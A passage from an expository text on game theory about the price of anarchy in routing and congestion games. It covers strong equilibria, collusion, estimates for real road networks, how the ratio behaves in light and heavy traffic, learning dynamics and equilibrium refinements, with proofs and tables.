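R ≥ Σₑ aₑ(hₑ − fₑ)².

This is never negative, as the previous step required. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the saving is then

C(f) − C(h) ≤ C(f) − D = Σₑ aₑfₑ(fₑ − hₑ) ≤ √R · √C(f) ≤ √ε · C(f). ∎

Cheng and Jiang find changes of order √ε even without long chains, in versions of Braess's network where no route has more than three roads. The effect is smaller on series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination. If no route in such a network has more than h roads, the total can fall by a fraction of at most about hε and rise by a fraction of at most ε. An app that exploits drivers' tolerance therefore risks little on such a network, but on a general network the harm from poor recommendations can be as large as the benefit from good ones.

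### Groups that switch together

A strong equilibrium is an outcome in which no group of players can all lower their delays by switching together. A single player counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and the bound of 5/2 still applies. The bad equilibrium of the original three-player game is not strong, because all three players would gain by returning to their first choices together.

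Some games have no strong equilibrium. In Braess's network with the free link, for example, all drivers would gain at the only equilibrium by returning to the old routes together. The same can happen with two players, as in the following game, a slightly altered small case of a construction that Kleer and Schäfer adapt from Christodoulou and colleagues. Each player chooses between a shared resource with latency x and a private one with constant latency 1.6. Two side resources, q and r, each have latency x/2. Player 1 must also use r with the shared resource or q with her private one, while player 2 must also use q with the shared resource or r with the private one.

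| | Player 2 shared | Player 2 private |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shared | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2 and 2.6 |
| Player 1 private | 2.6 and 2 | 2.1 and 2.1 |

Each player saves 0.1 by choosing the shared resource, whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both choose it and have a delay of 2.5. They would both be better off if both chose private resources, but then each would gain by switching back alone.

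When each player uses a single resource, every pure Nash equilibrium is strong, meaning that no group can switch resources so that every member gains. Suppose a group did. If the load on some resource rose, a member who joined it would face at least the delay she would have faced by switching there alone. Switching alone does not help at an equilibrium, so she did not gain. Hence no load rose, and since the number of players is fixed, all loads stayed the same. The members' combined delay was therefore unchanged, so they cannot all have gained.

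Allowing players to move in groups therefore does not improve the general bound for affine games. In the tree of servers by Caragiannis and colleagues, each client uses one server, so the equilibria whose ratios approach 5/2 are all strong. Almost every client would gain if all moved away from the root, but each needs the next one along to make room, and the clients at the far ends would gain nothing by moving.

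Strong equilibrium allows any group to form for a single move. Groups can also be permanent, with members who minimise their combined delay. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) describes this as altruism confined to the group. It reports that Hayrapetyan and colleagues found that such groups can produce equilibria with higher social cost than without collusion.

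The three-road network shows how this can happen if road 2 always takes 1.5 and the drivers who may use it form one group. If they acted separately, they would all stay on road 1 and everybody would have a delay of 1. As a group, they move half their members to road 2 to reduce the delay for the rest. Selfish drivers from road 3 then fill the space they leave, so road 1 is as slow as before. The group's average delay rises from 1 to 1.25, and nobody else benefits. The group sees no better split because it takes the outsiders' routes as fixed, as a single myopic driver would.

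## How near do real networks and typical play come to the worst case?

Most estimates of the ratio for real road networks lie between 1 and 1.5. It depends heavily on the amount of traffic, and with polynomial latencies it tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. In atomic games, the exact worst case requires every player to be indifferent between her equilibrium choice and her choice in the social optimum, and players who learn gradually tend to drift away from such equilibria. But a small change to the latencies removes the indifference and leaves an equilibrium that is almost as bad, so stricter definitions of equilibrium do not lower the bound of 5/2.

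### Estimates for real roads

Traffic data can show how long journeys take, but not how long they would take under the best possible routing. Every estimate of the ratio between the two therefore relies on a model of the optimum or a bound on it.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) simulated traffic between one origin and one destination in each of three cities, modelling both the optimum and the equilibrium. They mapped the main roads using Google Maps and gave each road the latency T(1 + 0.2(x/K)¹⁰), where T is the travel time on the empty road and K is its capacity.

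| City | Trip | Highest ratio | Roads whose closure would cut travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 of 246 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 of 217 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 of 319 |

The Boston peak occurs at 10,000 vehicles per hour, which Youn and colleagues consider realistic. Even these peaks are far below the worst case over all networks, which is about 3.5 for latencies of degree 10. But the simulations include no other traffic, and the ratios and harmful roads could be different in real traffic with many origins and destinations.

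In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used speeds recorded every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic flows, which they assumed were an equilibrium. They then estimated the latencies and trip demands that would best explain those flows, and computed the optimum for them. For the evening periods of April 2012, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks. They describe this as a potential efficiency gain of 50%, which means cutting total travel time by a third.

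On some days the ratio for one of the networks exceeded 2.2, which is above the worst case of 2.151 for latencies of degree 4. The fitted latencies may be steeper than that. But the observed flows are only approximately an equilibrium of the fitted model, so part of the measured ratio may come from errors in the data or the model instead of selfish routing.

In Singapore's National Science Experiment, students carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) compares the morning travel times of a sample of 15,875 students with Google's times for the same trips in free-flowing traffic. No routing can make the total travel time lower than it would be in free-flowing traffic, so the ratio of actual to free-flow total time is an upper bound on the ratio of actual to optimal total time. This bound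 is 1.34 overall, 1.86 for car journeys and 1.18 for public transport.

Public transport accounts for about three quarters of the free-flow travel time in the sample, so the overall figure mainly reflects buses and trains. The upper bound for cars, 1.86, is too loose to be very informative, since the true ratio could be as low as 1. An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), also gave lower bounds of 1.11 overall and 1.40 for cars. These relied on the assumption that optimal journeys take no longer than Google's times for heavy traffic, and the revised version omits them.

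The same data offer a rough test of whether commuters are at equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same mode of transport. Students who were not the fastest in their group took on average about 6 minutes longer than the fastest, and the average journey took about 29 minutes. Travel times were therefore less equal than a Wardrop equilibrium requires, even though 94% of the students who always used the same mode also kept to the same route.

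The worst-case networks also offer drivers choices that few real drivers face. On Pigou's two roads, the narrow road takes no time when empty and the wide road always takes 1, so the wide road is infinitely longer in free-flowing traffic. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) found that close to 80% of Singapore commuters used routes whose free-flow time was less than twice the shortest available. If all drivers consider only such routes, the worst-case price of anarchy falls considerably.

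| Latencies | Any routes | Free-flow time at most twice the shortest | The same, on networks of separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1.333 | 1.207 | 1.143 |
| Degree 4 | 2.151 | 1.699 | 1.365 |

A version of Pigou's network with latencies 1 + x and 2 reaches the affine value in the last column. At equilibrium all traffic takes the first road and the total latency is 2, while an even split gives 7/4, so the ratio is 8/7. With this restriction the network's shape does matter, because routes that share roads allow worse equilibria than separate ones. The remaining 20% or so of commuters do not satisfy the assumption, so the lower bounds apply to a plausible model of Singapore's traffic but not strictly to the traffic itself.

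### Light and heavy traffic

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that as traffic grows in each of Boston, London and New York, the ratio starts at 1, oscillates at intermediate levels and then returns to 1. Pigou's network with M units of traffic shows why.

| Traffic M | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
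| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |

Up to M = 1/2, it is best for everyone to take the narrow road. Between 1/2 and 1, a planner would send the traffic above 1/2 to the wide road, but selfish drivers all stay on the narrow one. Above 1, some of them use the wide road too. The waste then stays at 1/4 while total travel time grows, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

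Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, proved that the ratio tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic on every network with polynomial latencies, however many origins and destinations it has. For affine latencies there is a short argument. Let f be the equilibrium, g the optimum and M the total traffic. By the variational inequality,

C(f) ≤ Σₑ (aₑfₑ + bₑ) · gₑ ≤ C(g) + Σₑ aₑfₑgₑ.

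No road carries more than M, so the last sum is at most AM², where A is the sum of all the slopes aₑ. If every route takes at least b when empty, C(g) is at least bM. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + AM/b, which tends to 1 as M goes to zero because drivers in light traffic barely affect one another's delays.

For heavy traffic, we can use the fact that f minimises the potential, which gives

C(f) + Σₑ bₑfₑ ≤ C(g) + Σₑ bₑgₑ.

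The sum on the right is at most BM, where B is the sum of all the fixed delays bₑ. If each of the m roads has a slope of at least a > 0, then C(g) is at least aM²/m by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + mB/(aM). This bound tends to 1 as M grows, because the fixed delays hardly matter in heavy traffic, and without them selfish drivers and a planner rank routes the same way.

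This is consistent with the worst-case theorem. For every amount of traffic M, the ratio is 4/3 in a Pigou network whose narrow road has latency x/M, but no single network with affine latencies keeps that ratio at all traffic levels.

The ratio need not tend to 1 for other latencies, even smooth and convex ones. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a counterexample with three parallel roads whose latencies keep oscillating in their rate of growth, however light or heavy the traffic, as with x², x²(1 + ½ sin(ln x)) and x²(1 + ½ cos(ln x)). Multiplying all traffic by e^(2π), or about 535, multiplies all three delays by a common factor and so leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio never equals 1, because the three roads never have equal delays and equal effects on other drivers at the same time. But the waste can be tiny, with a ratio of only 1.003 at about 2.82 units of traffic.

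Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also computed the ratio for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research, with 528 pairs of origins and destinations. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. At the median traffic of about 360,000 trips per hour, it is about 1.005 and already falling back towards 1.

The ratio can be close to 1 even when traffic flows badly, because if every road is jammed, even perfect routing may barely reduce the delay. Monnot and colleagues therefore prefer their comparison with empty roads, which also counts the delay that drivers cause simply by travelling. But for a planner who can only change routes, the ratio to the optimum is the relevant measure.

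In a real city, traffic from the suburbs can grow while other traffic shrinks. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, treat the price of anarchy as a function of all the demands at once. They prove that it varies smoothly except on a set of demands with zero volume, where the set of routes in use changes. With affine latencies, flat boundaries divide the possible demands into regions, and the price of anarchy within each region is highest on its boundary, where some route is just coming into or going out of use.

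The set of roads in use changes at exactly twice as much traffic in equilibrium as in the optimum, because halving an equilibrium flow gives the optimum for half the traffic. On Pigou's roads, the planner starts to use the wide road at M = 1/2, and selfish drivers start to use it at M = 1, where the price of anarchy peaks.

### Why the worst case leaves players indifferent

The proof of the 5/2 bound for atomic games adds up one inequality per player, based on the fact that she does not gain by switching to her choice in the optimal outcome. If any player would lose by switching, the summed inequality is strict and the ratio is below 5/2, so every player is indifferent in a game that reaches 5/2. Hill and colleagues prove that players are also indifferent in the worst cases when each resource has a toll that depends only on its own latency function and load, even if the tolls are well designed.

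The earlier bound of 5/(2 + 3S), where S is the stability margin, implies that an equilibrium with twice the optimal cost has a margin of at most 1/6.

A small margin, however, hardly improves the guarantee. Suppose the latency of each g resource in the three-player game that reaches 5/2 is cx instead of x, with c slightly above 1. In the bad equilibrium, each player has a delay of 4 + c and would have 3 + 2c if she returned to her first choice, so she strictly prefers to stay. At the optimum, her delay is 1 + c. With c = 1.1, the ratio is 5.1/2.1, or about 2.43, and the margin is about 2%. That ratio is exactly the highest the bound allows for that margin, and the same is true for every c above 1.

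### Do learning players end up in the worst case?

Indifference also makes an equilibrium unstable if players experiment. In the original three-player game, suppose player i makes her first choice with probability pᵢ. The expected potential is

12 − 2(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃).

In the bad equilibrium all three probabilities are zero and the potential is 12, its maximum, compared with 6 at the optimum. Player 1 saves 2(p₂ + p₃) on average by making her first choice instead of her second, so she is indifferent only if the other two are certain to make their second choices. If all three experiment even slightly, each does better with her first choice, and gradual learning leads them to the optimum.

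Piliouras and colleagues prove a general version of this for the standard games that reach 5/2, including the four-driver network with three junctions. In these games, the bad equilibrium is a strict saddle of the potential, a point where the potential is level but curves downwards in at least one direction. When players use smooth learning rules that follow the slope of the potential, the set of starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium has zero volume.

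Players can take a long time to leave the bad equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the probability p of a choice grows at a rate of p(1 − p) times that choice's advantage. If all three players start with p = 0.1, they need about 2.5 units of time to reach p = 1/2, but if they start with p = 0.001, they need about 250. Players who never experiment and move only for a strict gain stay in the bad equilibrium forever.

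Piliouras and colleagues add that the bad equilibrium attracts only a negligible share of starting points if a small change to the game makes it strict. We can check this in the version with latency cx, where player 1 saves (c + 1)(p₂ + p₃) − (c − 1) by making her first choice. Suppose each player changes her probability at a rate equal to her saving, keeping it between 0 and 1. If the three probabilities add up to more than 3(c − 1)/(2(c + 1)), they move away from the bad equilibrium. The share of random starting points that can lead there is therefore no larger than the share whose sum is at or below that value.

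| c | Ratio at the bad equilibrium | Stability margin | Starting points that can lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | None of positive volume |
| 1.1 | 2.43 | 2.0% | At most 0.006% |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 9.1% | At most 0.45% |
| 2 | 2 | 16.7% | At most 2.1% |

In this game, random starts rarely lead to a bad equilibrium, even a strict one. But when a road opens or closes, players start from their old routes, which may be close to a bad equilibrium of the new game.

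Other inefficient equilibria are stable. In the games with a price of stability of about 1.577, the inefficient choices can be strictly dominant, so any learning rule that favours choices with less delay leads to them. The typical ratio in those games is therefore close to 1.577. The 4/3 bound for drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic does not depend on unstable equilibria either. On Pigou's roads, the equilibrium is unique and minimises the potential, and drivers who learn in small enough steps approach it.

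Piliouras and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds have little to do with typical learning and argue for measures based on the outcomes that learning reaches. Their theorems support this for the standard examples behind the 5/2 bound. The bound is still true, and it applies even when the players' starting point and learning rule are unknown, whereas a measure of typical outcomes has to specify both.

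### Stricter definitions of equilibrium

Economists have long tried to exclude implausible Nash equilibria by allowing for mistakes. In a perfect equilibrium, introduced by Reinhard Selten in 1975, each player's choice must remain sensible when everyone has some tiny probability of making any possible choice by mistake. Formally, it is a limit of equilibria of games with such forced mistakes as the probability of a mistake goes to zero. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires mistakes that lower a player's payoff more to be much less likely than those that lower it less.

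These refinements can remove very bad outcomes. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But it isn't a perfect equilibrium, because a player who thinks the other might choose A by mistake does better with A. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this kind to show that perfect equilibria can be arbitrarily better than the worst Nash equilibrium.

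The bad equilibrium of the original three-player congestion game is not perfect either, again because mistakes by the others make a player's first choice strictly better. With c = 1.1, however, the bad equilibrium is strict. If each player mistakenly makes her first choice less than 2% of the time, the others still prefer their second choices, so the equilibrium is perfect. It is also proper, because each player has two choices and so only one possible mistake. As c approaches 1 from above, the ratio approaches 5/2, so the price of anarchy of affine games is still 5/2 if only perfect or proper equilibria count.

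Anagnostides and colleagues use a different argument, based on computational complexity, to prove a lower bound for polynomial latencies of degree d. Paccagnan and Gairing had shown that it is NP-hard to approximate the optimal social cost within any factor below the Bell number B(d + 1), the number of ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is in PLS, a class of local search problems, provided that each player's list of choices is not too long. If the social cost of every such equilibrium were less than B(d + 1) times the optimum, local search would solve an NP-hard problem. This is impossible unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

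Explicit games give higher values without that assumption. In the earlier games where each player uses either her own resource or all the others, the bad equilibrium is strict for the latencies x², x³ and x⁴. It is therefore also perfect and proper, as all strict equilibria are.

| Degree | Bell number bound | Ratio at strict equilibria | Price of anarchy for all pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
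| 1 | 2 | Approaches 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9.583 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 41.54 |
| 4 | 52 | 243 | 267.6 |

The complexity argument applies to any type of equilibrium that local search can find, so no such refinement can bring the guarantee below the Bell number. A guarantee below 2 for affine games would need an equilibrium concept that is harder to compute, or a restriction on the games.
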